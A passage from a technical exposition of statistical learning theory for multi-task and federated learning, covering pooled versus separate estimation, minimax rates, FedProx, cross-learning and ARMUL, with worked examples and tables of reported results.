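which is Baxter's a + b/m divided by n. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most √(Lc) + c, where L is the lowest attainable average loss. With c = 0.01, that is 0.06 if L is 0.25 and 0.01 if L is zero.

Features learned on some tasks may also serve a new one. Baxter's bound requires about W training tasks for this, but he thinks it is very weak in practice. In his experiment with Peter Bartlett, features learned on 400 Japanese characters worked for some 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights. Watkins and colleagues require the training tasks to be diverse, meaning that any features that are poor for the new task must also be noticeably poor for the training tasks. If the training tasks never use colour, for example, a network can discard colour and still do well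 on them, but it may then do badly on the new task. *Features Are Fate*, a theory of transfer learning for regression, likewise finds that transfer beats training from scratch when the pre-trained model's features represent the new task well.

### Averaging over tasks or over examples

Baxter gives every task the same number of examples. When the numbers differ, a learner can average the loss over tasks or over examples, as with the shops in the first section. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, argue that the choice depends on the goal. Averaging over tasks suits a company that treats each customer as a task and wants to serve each one well. Averaging over examples is better if the tasks are products, the examples are individual sales, and the company wants as few wrong predictions as possible.

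Suppose nine tasks have 100 examples each and a tenth has 10,000. If a method is wrong on 20% of the examples in the small tasks and 1% in the large one, its error is 18.1% averaged over tasks and 2.6% averaged over examples.

The guarantees also depend on whether errors are averaged over tasks or over examples. The average of the tasks' training errors is as noisy as if every task had 111 examples, the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, although the ordinary mean is 1,090. A bound on the average over tasks therefore behaves as if there were 1,110 examples in total, while a bound on the average over examples uses all 10,900. If the bounds shrink with the square root of the number of examples, the first is about three times as wide.

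Bounds can shrink faster, in proportion to 1/N, when the training error is close to zero. Earlier proofs of these fast rates for multi-task learning needed tasks of equal size. Applied to tasks of unequal size, they give a bound that depends on the smallest sample, so more data for the other tasks would not improve it. Zakerinia and Lampert keep a separate term for each task and bound the sum of these terms, weighted by sample size, so a task with few examples doesn't weaken the guarantee for a task with many.

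One test of the bounds used unequal tasks made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with three classes per task and a pre-trained network of about 5.5 million weights. For the error averaged over tasks, the standard bound was 0.307, the bound based on the smallest sample was 0.347, and the best new bound was 0.270. For the error averaged over examples, the bound fell from 0.300 to 0.262. On CIFAR-100, where the training error was much higher, the bound on the error averaged over tasks barely improved, from 0.595 to 0.591.

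### How wide the shared layer can be

Tasks that share a layer do not necessarily benefit from each other's data. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that for linear regressions the benefit vanishes once the layer has as many features as there are tasks. The layer can then give each task its own feature, equal to the prediction of that task's separate regression, and each output layer can use only its own task's feature. Every task then has its lowest possible training loss, so ERM returns the separate estimates.

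Baxter's formula is consistent with this. If each feature is a weighted sum of p inputs, then W = pk, and each task needs about k + pk/m examples. With 100 inputs and ten tasks, that is about 11 examples per task for one feature and 110 for ten, whereas a separate regression has only 100 coefficients to estimate.

A layer that is too narrow does a different kind of harm by restricting how the tasks' coefficient vectors can differ. With one feature, they can differ only by a scale factor, so the learned feature is a compromise between tasks whose true coefficients point in different directions.

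Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, calculate the error at each width when m regressions have the same inputs and different outcomes. They suppose that each task's coefficients are a common vector plus an independent random part. Let τ² be the average squared effect of the random part on a prediction, and s = σ²p/(n − p) the error of a separate fit, where σ² is the noise variance. With r shared features, the average error over the tasks comes to about

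τ²(1 − r/m) + s · r/m.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The error is linear in r, so the best width is always either the smallest or the largest. If τ² is below s, a single feature is best. Otherwise, no shared layer narrower than m beats separate regressions. This break-even point is the same as the one for averages in the first section.

With ten tasks, 100 inputs, 1,000 examples per task and σ² = 1/4, separate estimation has error s = 0.028. If τ = 0.1, the error is 0.012 with one shared feature and 0.019 with five. If τ = 0.2, it is 0.039 with one and 0.034 with five, so separate estimation is better. The all-or-nothing answer depends on the assumption that the tasks' own parts point in random directions. If they lay in a few common directions, a layer just wide enough to hold those directions would remove nearly all the bias and keep much of the reduction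 in variance.

### Two regressions fitted as one

With two tasks, the shared layer has an effect only if it has a single feature. Yang and colleagues also give both tasks the same output weight, which turns hard parameter sharing into the pooled estimator, least squares on the merged data. They ask when this estimator predicts the target task better than least squares on the target data alone. The target has nₜ examples, the source nₛ, and N = nₜ + nₛ. Both tasks have p inputs and noise variance σ². For now, the inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, and D² is the mean squared difference between the two tasks' best predictions. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, D is the distance between the true coefficient vectors.

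The formulas hold in the limit where p and the sample sizes grow in proportion, and in simulations they were already accurate for p between 50 and 100. With q = nₛ/N, the source's share of the data, the pooled estimator has

variance = σ²p/(N − p)

squared bias = D²(q² + q(1 − q)p/(N − p)).

The separate estimator has no bias, and its variance is σ²p/(nₜ − p).

The first part of the bias also occurs when estimating averages, where the pooled estimate moves a fraction q of the way to the source. The second part occurs in regression but not with averages, because the estimate moves by different amounts in different directions of the input space, depending on how informative the source sample happens to be in each. The average shift is q, but the variation around it adds to the squared error. This second part disappears when N is much larger than p.

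As the source grows without limit, the pooled error approaches D². When the target has at least about three examples per input, there are three cases. Pooling helps at any source size if D² is no larger than the separate error, and it never helps if D² is above σ²nₜ/(nₜ − p). In between, it helps up to a certain number of source examples and hurts beyond that.

For the target's regression, a source example has extra noise, because its outcome is off by the difference between the two tasks' predictions, which has variance D². There is an upper limit because, if this noise is too large, even the first source example does more harm than good. The limit exists only because pooling gives every example the same weight. A small enough weight on the source always helps, as in the last section.

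Yang and colleagues simulate a target task with 300 examples, 100 inputs and σ² = 1/4. The separate error is 0.125, and the two limits for D² are 0.125 and 0.375. The table gives the pooled error, calculated from the formulas, for four of their distances.

| Source examples | D² = 0.08 | D² = 0.18 | D² = 0.245 | D² = 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 300 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
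| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.405 |

In the second column, the error is lowest, at 0.102, with about 200 source examples, and it rises above the error of separate estimation at about 840. In the third column, it rises above that error at about 320. In the last column, it is higher throughout.

A learner with too much source data can discard some. At D² = 0.18, dropping 800 of 1,000 source examples lowers the error from 0.130 to 0.102. Yang and colleagues suggest adding source examples until performance on the target starts to drop, which requires held-out target data to measure. They also prove that choosing the better of the pooled and separate estimators achieves the minimax rate if the two samples are larger than p and not too different in size. The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't rule out a method that cuts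 the error by a further fifth.

### When the inputs differ

For the web users two sections ago, a difference in which sites people visit could ruin a merged classifier. In a linear regression with the same true coefficients in both tasks, the pooled estimator stays unbiased whatever the inputs are, and always beats the separate one. The inputs still affect how much it gains. Yang and colleagues show that the variance is

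(σ²/N) · Σ 1/(α₁λᵢ² + α₂),

where the sum runs over p directions, λᵢ is the ratio of the source inputs' standard deviation to the target's in direction i, and α₁ and α₂ are two numbers that solve a pair of equations in the sample sizes and the ratios. If every λᵢ is 1, this becomes σ²p/(N − p) again.

Suppose the source inputs vary four times as much as the target's in half of the directions and a quarter as much in the other half. With the same target as before, the equations give an error of 0.062 with 100 source examples, compared with 0.083 when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. With 1,000 source examples, the errors are 0.040 and 0.021 respectively. Yang and colleagues prove that when the ratios come in reciprocal pairs like these, a difference in input distribution helps if the source has fewer examples than the target and hurts if it has more.

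In the directions where the source inputs vary little, a source example carries a sixteenth as much information as a target example, so 1,000 of them are worth about 62 target examples. They reduce the error in those directions from about 0.063 to 0.039, whereas 1,000 examples with the target's distribution would reduce it to about 0.010. A small source can't do much in any direction by itself, so it helps more by being very informative about half of them. The comparison favors the differing inputs, though, because keeping the product of the ratios at 1 gives the source inputs about eight times the target's total variance.

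When the coefficients differ as well, whether pooling helps can depend on the inputs. Wu and colleagues simulated noiseless regressions with a single shared feature, where the source's coefficients were nearly parallel to the target's (cosine about 0.96). A source whose inputs varied in the same directions as the target's improved performance on the target. A source with the same coefficients but inputs that varied mainly in other directions made performance on the target worse until it had many examples.

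Their theorem guarantees a small error for large sources, but only if the sine of the angle times the target inputs' condition number is at most 1/3. The condition number is the ratio of the inputs' largest spread in any direction to their smallest. At this angle it would have to be below 1.2, but in the simulation it was on the order of 100, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that motivates it. As a practical remedy, they insert a matrix for each task, trained to align that task's inputs with the shared layer. On five language-understanding tasks, this raised the average score of the 2018 model BERT by 2.35%.

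There is still no exact formula for the bias with arbitrary inputs and different coefficients. Yang and colleagues give one for targets whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Pooling in some directions only

*Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization*, by Sui, Xu and colleagues, builds on the idea that it makes sense to pool two tasks only in directions where both have informative data. The prediction for each task is a function common to all tasks plus a sum of shared features with task-specific weights βⱼ. The method adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the tasks' weights.

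To set the penalty for two tasks, Sui and colleagues ask how much their predictions would change if both had to use the same weights, chosen to keep the total squared change as small as possible. With a single feature, let its mean square be S₁ in one task and S₂ in the other. The smallest total change is then half of

(β₁ − β₂)² · 2S₁S₂/(S₁ + S₂).

The factor on the right is the harmonic mean of S₁ and S₂, which is close to zero if either is. For S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 0.01 it is 0.0198, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.505. An ordinary mean would force the two weights together even though the second task has almost no data on whether they agree. With several features, the mean squares become matrices and the same rule applies in each direction.

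Sui and colleagues derive the exact error for fixed features and equal sample sizes. In each direction, the method keeps a fraction w of the estimated difference between tasks. The error has the same form as for the batting averages, except that w varies with the direction. w is close to 1 where the tasks' data barely overlap and smaller where they overlap well. If all tasks have the same inputs, w is the same in every direction and the method is ordinary shrinkage.

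The experiment compared neural networks on 48 simulated tasks with 100 training examples each. In the setting where inputs differed across tasks, the tasks formed six groups, and each group's inputs varied mainly along four directions specific to that group. The table gives the average excess risk.

| What differs between tasks | Pooled | Separate | Shared features | Pooling by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
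| Nothing | 0.102 | 0.391 | 0.228 | 0.102 |
| Inputs only | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Weights only | 1.134 | 0.637 | 0.771 | 0.657 |
| Both, moderately | 0.107 | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.089 |
| Both, strongly | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.106 |

Plain feature sharing has an error between those of the pooled and separate networks in every row but the last. Pooling by direction is close to the better of those networks in the first three rows and beats both in the last two. In those two rows, tasks with similar inputs had similar weights, which is the case the penalty is designed for. Each task had 200 validation examples for choosing the penalty strength and when to stop training, but only 100 training examples.

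The differences between methods are smaller on real data. Sui and colleagues predicted the activity of two genes from that of other genes in 11 tissues of the central nervous system, with 152 to 255 samples per tissue. Averaged over both genes, the error was 0.553 for separate networks, 0.498 for the pooled network, 0.488 for shared features and 0.481 for pooling by direction. Duan and Wang's method, applied to the learned features, had an error of 0.482. Results varied by about 0.02 between repetitions. The best amount of pooling differed between the two genes. For *JAM2*, sharing features gave a clearly lower error than pooling everything (0.285 against 0.318), while for *SH2D2A* the pooled network had the lowest error, 0.679.

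## Federated learning across many devices

The methods so far need one learner with access to every task's data. But phones hold search histories, purchases and health records that their owners may not want to hand over, and hospitals face similar limits on sharing patients' files. Federated learning trains models on such data while leaving the data where they are. Each device, whether a phone or a hospital's computer, is a task.

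The most common method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It repeats three steps:

1. A server sends the current model to the devices.
2. Each device changes the model by a few gradient steps on its own training loss.
3. The devices send back their changed models, and the server averages them, weighting each device by its number of examples.

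The server therefore receives models but no data. If every device takes a single gradient step, device j turns the parameters θ into θ − ηgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of its own loss and η is the step size. The weighted average of these models is θ minus η times the weighted average gradient, which is exactly one gradient step on the merged data. Taking more steps per round reduces communication, but each device's model drifts towards its own solution between rounds, and training converges more slowly when the devices differ. With suitable step sizes it still reaches the pooled estimator. In purely local training, the opposite extreme, each device runs ERM on its own data and sends nothing, which gives the separate estimator.

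### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the minimax rate

An upper bound limits the error of one method on every problem in a given class. A lower bound means that every method has at least that much error on some problem in the class. If a method's upper bound and the lower bound shrink at the same rate with more data, that rate is the minimax rate, and the method is optimal up to a constant factor.

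The minimax rate for estimating one average from n observations with noise variance 1 is 1/n. The sample mean has an expected squared error of 1/n, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, suppose the true average is either 0 or 1/√n. These values are so close that even the best test picks the wrong one 31% of the time. An estimate nearer to the wrong value is off by at least half the gap, so its squared error is at least 1/(4n). Any method therefore has an expected squared error of at least 0.077/n for at least one of the two values. The two bounds differ by a factor of 13, but both shrink as 1/n.

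### The errors of pooled and local training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) derive the minimax rate for many devices in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*. They assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at least a and at most b, for some a > 0. The excess risk at distance r from a device's best model then lies between ar²/2 and br²/2. They also assume that the loss is bounded and that its gradient at each device's best model has bounded variance. Logistic regression meets these conditions if the inputs and coefficients are bounded and each device has enough data, but neural networks don't.

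Heterogeneity is a number R such that the mean squared distance of the devices' best models from their centre is at most R². For devices with n examples each, Chen and colleagues prove that the average excess risk is at most of the order of

- 1/n, which equals m/N, for local training
- 1/N + R² for pooled training.

The proof for local training bounds how much the fitted model depends on any one example. Replacing one of n examples changes the slope of the average loss by an amount proportional to 1/n. Because the curvature is at least a, the minimum moves by at most a distance proportional to 1/(an). Since the model depends so little on each example, its expected loss exceeds its training loss by no more than the order of 1/n.

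In pooled training, each example is one of N, so the same argument gives 1/N. The R² term comes from comparing the pooled model with the centre of the devices' best models. The pooled model minimises training loss on the merged data, so its training loss is no higher than the centre's. Averaged over devices, the centre's expected loss is at most bR²/2 above that of each device's own best model.

If every device lies within R of the centre, pooled training has a guarantee of the same form for each device, with worse constants.

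The bounds are lowest when each device's weight is proportional to its number of examples. Giving every device equal weight replaces N in the bounds with m times the harmonic mean of the sample sizes. This is the same effective sample size that limited Zakerinia and Lampert's averages over tasks.

### Why no other method has a better rate

The lower bound extends the argument with two possible averages. Suppose each device tosses a coin to decide whether its true average is 0 or δ. The coins are independent, so only a device's own n observations give information about its coin. If R is above 1/√n, taking δ = 1/√n gives an error of at least 0.077/n, as before. If R is smaller, taking δ = R makes the two values even harder to tell apart, and the error is at least 0.077R². Therefore no method can guarantee an error below 0.077 times the smaller of 1/n and R².

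A set of identical devices also belongs to the class, whatever R is. Even a method that knows they are identical has only N examples, so its error is at least of order 1/N. Together, the two arguments give a lower bound of order

1/N + min(1/n, R²).

Chen and colleagues carry this out for logistic regression, with one coin for each coefficient on each device. They assume that devices have similar numbers of examples, that each device has at least a constant multiple of d examples for d coefficients, and that the number of devices grows no faster than some power of n. They then use strong convexity to convert the error in the coefficients into excess risk. Pooled training matches the lower bound if R² is below 1/n, and local training matches it if R² is above 1/n.

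### A hundred devices with 500 examples each

With 100 devices and 500 examples each, N is 50,000. Ignoring constants, local training has an error of 0.002 and pooled training has an error of 0.00002 + R². The two errors are equal when R is about 0.045.

| R | Local | Pooled | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00200 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.00200 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| 0.03 | 0.00200 | 0.00092 | 0.00092 |
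| 0.045 | 0.00200 | 0.00205 | 0.00202 |
| 0.1 | 0.00200 | 0.01002 | 0.00202 |

The threshold for R² is m/N, which equals 1/n. As with averages, recruiting more devices therefore doesn't make pooling suitable for devices that differ more from one another.

### Training both and comparing

The learner doesn't know R, so for prediction problems Chen and colleagues suggest training both separate and pooled models and deploying whichever has the lower error on held-out data. Each device can test the models on its own held-out examples and send the server only the two error rates. This rule is rate-optimal because one of the two approaches always is.

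Suppose each of the 100 devices holds back 100 examples, and exactly one of the two models, pooled or local, is right on 10% of them. With all 10,000 held-out examples, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to choose one option for all devices. If each device chose for itself, the standard error would be about 3 points, and many devices would choose wrongly. As with the radon counties, the data give a much more precise estimate of the average than of any one task.

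The rule has no direct equivalent for problems without labels, where it is hard to measure how good a model is. The learner would have to estimate R, which Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### What "optimal up to constants" hides

For averages with noise variance 1, the lower bound from the coin argument can be up to 26 times smaller than the error of the better of pooled and local training. Most of that gap comes from the proof, since ideal shrinkage of the batting averages could reduce the error by at most a factor of two. Halving the error is often worthwhile, but minimax rates leave out constant factors.

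The constants are much larger for logistic regression. With ten coefficients, inputs of +1 or −1, and a space of allowed coefficients 2 units across, Chen and colleagues' formulas give b = 2.5, a maximum loss B of about 6.3, and an a of only about 0.0018, because the loss is nearly flat where predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The upper bound for local training is bB/(an), and the lower bound for strongly differing devices is ab/n. Ignoring further unspecified constants, the upper bound is about two million times the lower bound.

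The threshold also depends on these constants. Under Chen and colleagues' rule for a known R, one pools when R² is at most B/(an). With 500 examples per device, this condition holds for any R up to about 2.7, which is more than the width of the coefficient space, so one would always pool. The figure of 0.045 above is therefore only an order of magnitude for well-behaved losses, and held-out data are a better guide than either number. Chen and colleagues warn that constants are crucial in practice and recommend the two baselines only as a starting point.

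### From a theorem to a question mark

The 2021 preprint presented the result as a "theorem of the alternative", meaning that exactly one of two statements holds. The 2023 journal version drops that theorem and describes the alternative as approximate, and its full title ends with a question mark. It has no explanation of the change, but its text contains good reasons for it. Near the threshold, both methods are optimal up to constants, so the alternative isn't strict. More importantly, the optimality result is for the worst set of devices with a given R, and a particular set may be much easier.

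Chen and colleagues give an example in which the devices form clusters. Suppose 100 devices fall into ten groups of ten, with identical devices within each group and large differences between groups. R is then very large, so by the theory each device should train locally, which gives an error of order 0.002. Pooling within each group would reduce this to 0.0002. The lower bound still holds because the class of problems it covers also includes sets of 100 unrelated devices, for which no method beats local training.

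Zhao, Wang and Lin (2023), in *The Aggregation–Heterogeneity Trade-off in Federated Learning*, use a similar two-cluster example to argue that R is the wrong measure because it ignores which devices are close to each other. They instead measure how fast the distance from a device to its j-th nearest neighbour grows with j, and pool each device with a limited number of neighbours, much like the rule for web users. Suppose the distance to the j-th nearest of the 100 devices is at most j/100. Then, ignoring constants, each device should use the data of about three devices, including itself, which gives an error of 0.0007 instead of 0.002.

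This works if the learner knows which devices are neighbours. Zhao and colleagues prove that otherwise no method can improve on the local rate of 1/n in the worst case. Their proof takes two devices whose parameters differ by about 1/√n and swaps them. The swap doesn't affect the other devices, so only the data from these two can reveal it, and n examples from each are too few to do so reliably. A learner can still find clusters that are far apart, as in Chen and colleagues' example, where it can use the local models to distinguish the groups. But small differences, which matter most near the threshold, are the hardest to detect.

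### How strongly to pull local models together

Instead of choosing one extreme, a learner can give each device its own model θⱼ and add a penalty for its distance from a global model θ₀, which the method learns at the same time:

average over devices of (training loss of θⱼ + (λ/2) · squared distance between θⱼ and θ₀).

With λ = 0 this is local training, and as λ grows it approaches pooled training. FedProx, an algorithm from 2018, works this way. For averages, with half the squared error as the loss, the solution keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of each device's distance from the grand mean, which is equivalent to the shrinkage of the batting averages. The ideal λ is the noise variance of a device's own average divided by V.

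Chen and colleagues could prove only that FedProx, with a well-chosen λ, has an average excess risk of order 1/N + min(1/n, R/√n). In the example with R = 0.01, this comes to 0.00047, about four times the lower bound. The guarantee for each device has √m/N in place of 1/N. They suspected that the gap came from their proof rather than from FedProx, because in a simulation a moderate λ of 0.44 did about as well as a method they knew to be optimal.

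Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, closed the gap. They assume a smooth, strongly convex loss, bounded gradient variance at each device's best model, equal sample sizes and a distance of at most R between every device and the centre. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they don't need a bounded set of parameters. They measure error as the squared distance from the device's best model, which under these assumptions is equivalent to excess risk up to constants. For any λ, the error is at most of the order of the smaller of

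- 1/N + R² + a term that vanishes as λ grows
- 1/n + (1/n + R²)λ + R²λ².

If λ is large when R is below 1/√n and small when R is above it, the error on every device is of order 1/N + min(1/n, R²), which matches the lower bound.

The proof shows that a strong pull gives nearly the pooled model and a weak pull nearly the local one, so it doesn't show any gain from values in between. The recommended λ therefore jumps at the threshold. For mean estimation with noise variance 1 and 500 observations on each of 100 devices, the conditions require λ to be at least 63 at R = 0.044 and at most 0.99 at R = 0.045. If every device lies at distance R from the centre, the best λ is about 1 in both cases and gives about half the error of the pooled or local model. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee that the method can match both baselines than as a guide to choosing λ.

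A strong pull also requires more communication. If b is 100 times a, Yu and colleagues' algorithm, FedCLUP, needs about twice as many rounds at λ = a as when λ is close to zero, 50 times as many at λ = b, and 100 times as many as λ approaches infinity. The total computation on the devices stays about the same. In their simulated logistic regressions, a weak pull converged faster both when devices were similar (R = 0.5) and when they differed more (R = 2). The strong pull gave a lower final error when devices were similar, but the weak pull did when they differed more.

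They also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten characters (EMNIST) and CIFAR-10, giving each device only some of the classes. The table shows test accuracy (%) in the low-heterogeneity setting.

| Data and model | Local | Weak pull | Medium pull | Strong pull | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 78.3 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| MNIST, 2-layer network | 81.9 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
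| MNIST, 5-layer network | 76.3 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| EMNIST, 5-layer network | 61.1 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-layer network | 62.4 | 61.0 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 80.4 |

Accuracy rose with the strength of the pull in every row, even for neural networks, which the theory doesn't cover. Plain pooling was more accurate than every pull strength in all rows but one, by seven points on CIFAR-10. These results agree with the theory for similar devices, but they test only one side of the threshold. The gain of 0.6 points on EMNIST is small, and the table gives no margins of error.

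Yu and colleagues suggest choosing λ by starting with a weak pull, which needs little communication, and strengthening it whenever the validation error stops improving.

### Fine-tuning the pooled model

Another common method trains a pooled model by federated averaging and then lets each device continue training on its own data. Chen and colleagues show that this method is also rate-optimal, by an argument they call almost trivial. With a strongly convex loss, gradient descent reaches the device's local solution from any starting point. Local training therefore starts at the pooled model and ends at the local one, and at least one of these is rate-optimal.

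The argument doesn't show when the device should stop. For averages, t gradient steps of size η from the grand mean move the estimate a fraction 1 − (1 − η)ᵗ of the way to the device's own average, so stopping early is another way to shrink. At η = 0.1, seven steps move it about halfway, the same as a pull of λ = 1. A device that stops at the right step can therefore do better than both the grand mean and its own average, but it needs held-out data to find that step.

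Chen and colleagues simulated logistic regression on five devices with 100 examples each, varying R from 0 to 20. Averaged over 100 runs, fine-tuning was roughly as accurate as the better of pooled and local training throughout the range. This matches the theory, though pooling can reduce variance only a little with five devices.

The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their losses have many minima and where training ends depends on where it starts. A fine-tuned network can therefore keep something from the pooled model even after long training on the device. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* reports that, in several empirical studies, the model from federated averaging generalised well to new tasks after a few fine-tuning steps. It attributes this to the devices' local updates, which lead the model to learn a useful representation of the inputs, as with the shared features of the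 last section. The minimax results don't cover this benefit, because they measure heterogeneity as a distance between best models, and Chen and colleagues note that this may not be a natural measure when the loss isn't convex.

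## Estimators that keep task models close to a common model

FedProx adds a penalty that pulls each device's model towards a global model, and the pull gets stronger with distance. The best penalty strength depends on how much the devices differ, which is unknown. Cross-learning instead sets a hard limit on the distance. ARMUL uses a pull that is equally strong at every distance, which removes the need to know how different the tasks are.

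### A limit on the distance

Cross-learning gives each task its own model θⱼ and adds a central model θ₀. Cerviño, Bazerque and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-task Supervised Learning via Cross-learning*, minimise the sum of the tasks' losses subject to

distance between θⱼ and θ₀ ≤ r, for every task.

Setting r = 0 gives pooled estimation, because all the models are equal, and a large enough r gives separate estimation, because the limit never takes effect. During training, each model takes a gradient step on its own task's data, and the method then replaces the models with the nearest set that satisfies the limit. Finding that set requires solving for only one number per task, so the method works even for networks with millions of weights.

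Cerviño and colleagues calculate the error in estimating two averages. Each sample mean has variance s, the true averages differ by g, and the two estimates can differ by at most r. If the sample means differ by less than r, they are used as the estimates. Otherwise, both are moved towards their midpoint until they differ by exactly r.

Suppose the learner knows g, but not which average is the larger, and sets r = g. The midpoint of the sample means has variance s/2. Half their difference also has variance s/2, its noise is independent of the midpoint's, and the limit affects only this part. Half of the time, noise makes the difference too large in the right direction, and the limit cuts it back to exactly g, which leaves no error. The rest of the time the limit does no harm, and the remaining error contributes at most half of s/2. The expected squared error of each estimate is therefore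 at most

s/2 + s/4 = 3s/4,

three quarters of the separate error, whatever the gap and the sample size.

The table shows the errors when the learner doesn't know the gap and always uses r = 2. Gaps and limits are in standard errors of a sample mean, and errors are in units of s.

| True gap | Separate | Pooled | Limit equal to the gap | Limit fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
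| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 9.50 | 0.75 | 4.50 |

A limit r above the true gap never increases the error. The pairs of averages that satisfy the limit form a convex set containing the true pair, and moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set cannot take it further from any point inside. When the true gap is well above the noise, a limit more than about 1.2 standard errors below it gives a larger error than separate estimation. The learner can't estimate the gap that precisely from the same data, because the difference between two sample means has a standard error of 1.4 on this scale. Setting r to the observed difference doesn't help, because it leaves the sample means unchanged.

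### Images and an epidemic

Cerviño and colleagues tested cross-learning on Office-Home, a collection of 15,500 images of objects in 65 categories. The images come from four domains (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs), and each domain is a task. The classifiers were networks with 4.9 million weights, based on the 2012 AlexNet design. The pooled network classified 33.97% of the test images correctly, and the separate networks 24.44%. Cross-learning was most accurate at r = 10⁻⁶, where it beat both the pooled and the separate networks, though Cerviño and colleagues show that accuracy only as a point on a curve. For art, the domain with the fewest images, cross-learning was nearly three times as accurate as separate training.

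The limit that worked best is suspiciously small. If the four networks lay within 10⁻⁶ of a common centre, any two would differ by less than a billionth per weight on average and would give almost every image the same label. Differences between the tasks' models could then hardly explain a gain over pooling. The networks may have been further apart, because the method enforces the limit only approximately, or the gain may come from some other difference in the training.

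In 2025, Agorio and colleagues moved the limit from the weights to the outputs, because networks with similar weights can still give very different answers. They limit the average difference between the outputs of a task's network and those of the central network on that task's training images. In a new Office-Home test without pre-training, the pooled network reached 35.59% accuracy, the separate networks 31.94% and cross-learning with limited outputs 44.5%. The paper's conclusion compares the 44.5% with the 2020 baselines, which makes the gain over separate training look like 20 points instead of 12.6. Agorio and colleagues also chose the best limit by accuracy on the test images, so 44.5% is somewhat optimistic, but cross-learning beat both baselines over a range of limits.

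In their other experiment, they tried to predict the peak of a COVID-19 wave in Argentina from its first ten days and complete waves from 13 other countries. They used the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people and has an infection rate and a recovery rate for each country. The recovery rate mainly affects the decline of a wave, which ten days of rising cases don't show.

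| Model for Argentina | Infection rate | Recovery rate | Error in peak size | Error in peak date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.148 | 0 | 2,474% | 108 days |
| Pooled | 0.350 | 0.280 | 76% | 8 days |
| Cross-learning, r = 0.1 | 0.661 | 0.439 | 0.07% | 0 days |

The separate model has a recovery rate of zero, so it predicts that nobody recovers. The pooled model has a plausible recovery rate but gives Argentina's own data little influence. Cross-learning estimates a recovery rate close to the other countries' and still adjusts to Argentina's ten days of data.

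An error of 0.07% is too low to expect again, because Agorio and colleagues found that r = 0.1 was best by comparing predictions with the wave that followed, which a forecaster on day ten could not have done. The better evidence for the method is that many other values of r also gave errors far below those of the two baselines. A forecaster could have chosen r by hiding the later part of each of the 13 earlier waves in turn and checking which value predicted it best.

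### What the 2025 theorem proves

Agorio and colleagues prove that, when estimating averages from data with normal noise, cross-learning has a lower expected error than both separate and pooled estimation. The theorem holds for any number of tasks that differ, including two. This seems to contradict Stein's result that, with one or two averages, no method beats separate estimation for every set of true averages.

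There is no contradiction, because the theorem lets r depend on the true averages. It takes the best r for each data set and then averages the errors over data sets. Finding that r requires comparing the estimates with the true averages. One step of the proof uses a radius at least as large as the distance from any true average to any sample mean. Agorio and colleagues say that this radius depends only on the data, but its formula includes the true averages.

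Choosing r with hindsight makes the result easy to reach. Picking whichever of the separate and pooled estimates is closer to the truth for each data set would also give a lower expected error than always using either one, since each is closer for some data sets.

For every set of true averages that are not all equal, some r fixed before seeing the data beats both baselines. A very small r beats pooling because it lets each estimate move slightly towards its own task's average, which lowers the squared bias in proportion to r and raises the variance only in proportion to r². An r just large enough to allow the true averages beats separate estimation, by the convexity argument above. One of these two choices therefore beats the better baseline, and so beats both. But the right r depends on the true averages, so the learner has to know something about the tasks or choose r by validation.

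### A pull that is the same at every distance

Cross-learning can move the model of an unusual task by any distance to bring it within the limit. Duan and Wang limit the movement instead. Their method, ARMUL (adaptive and robust multi-task learning), minimises the sum over tasks of

training loss of θⱼ + λ · distance between θⱼ and θ₀.

FedProx has the squared distance in this place, and leaving out the square has two effects, which are easiest to see for averages. Let xⱼ be the sample mean of task j and c the centre, and take half the squared error as the loss. The estimate θ then minimises

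(θ − xⱼ)²/2 + λ|θ − c|.

Above c, the slope of this expression is θ − xⱼ + λ, which is zero at θ = xⱼ − λ. That point lies above c only if xⱼ is more than λ above c. In the same way, there is a minimum at xⱼ + λ if xⱼ is more than λ below c. In all other cases the minimum is at the kink, θ = c. So:

- If xⱼ is within λ of the centre, the estimate is exactly c.
- If xⱼ is further away, the estimate moves from xⱼ towards c by exactly λ.

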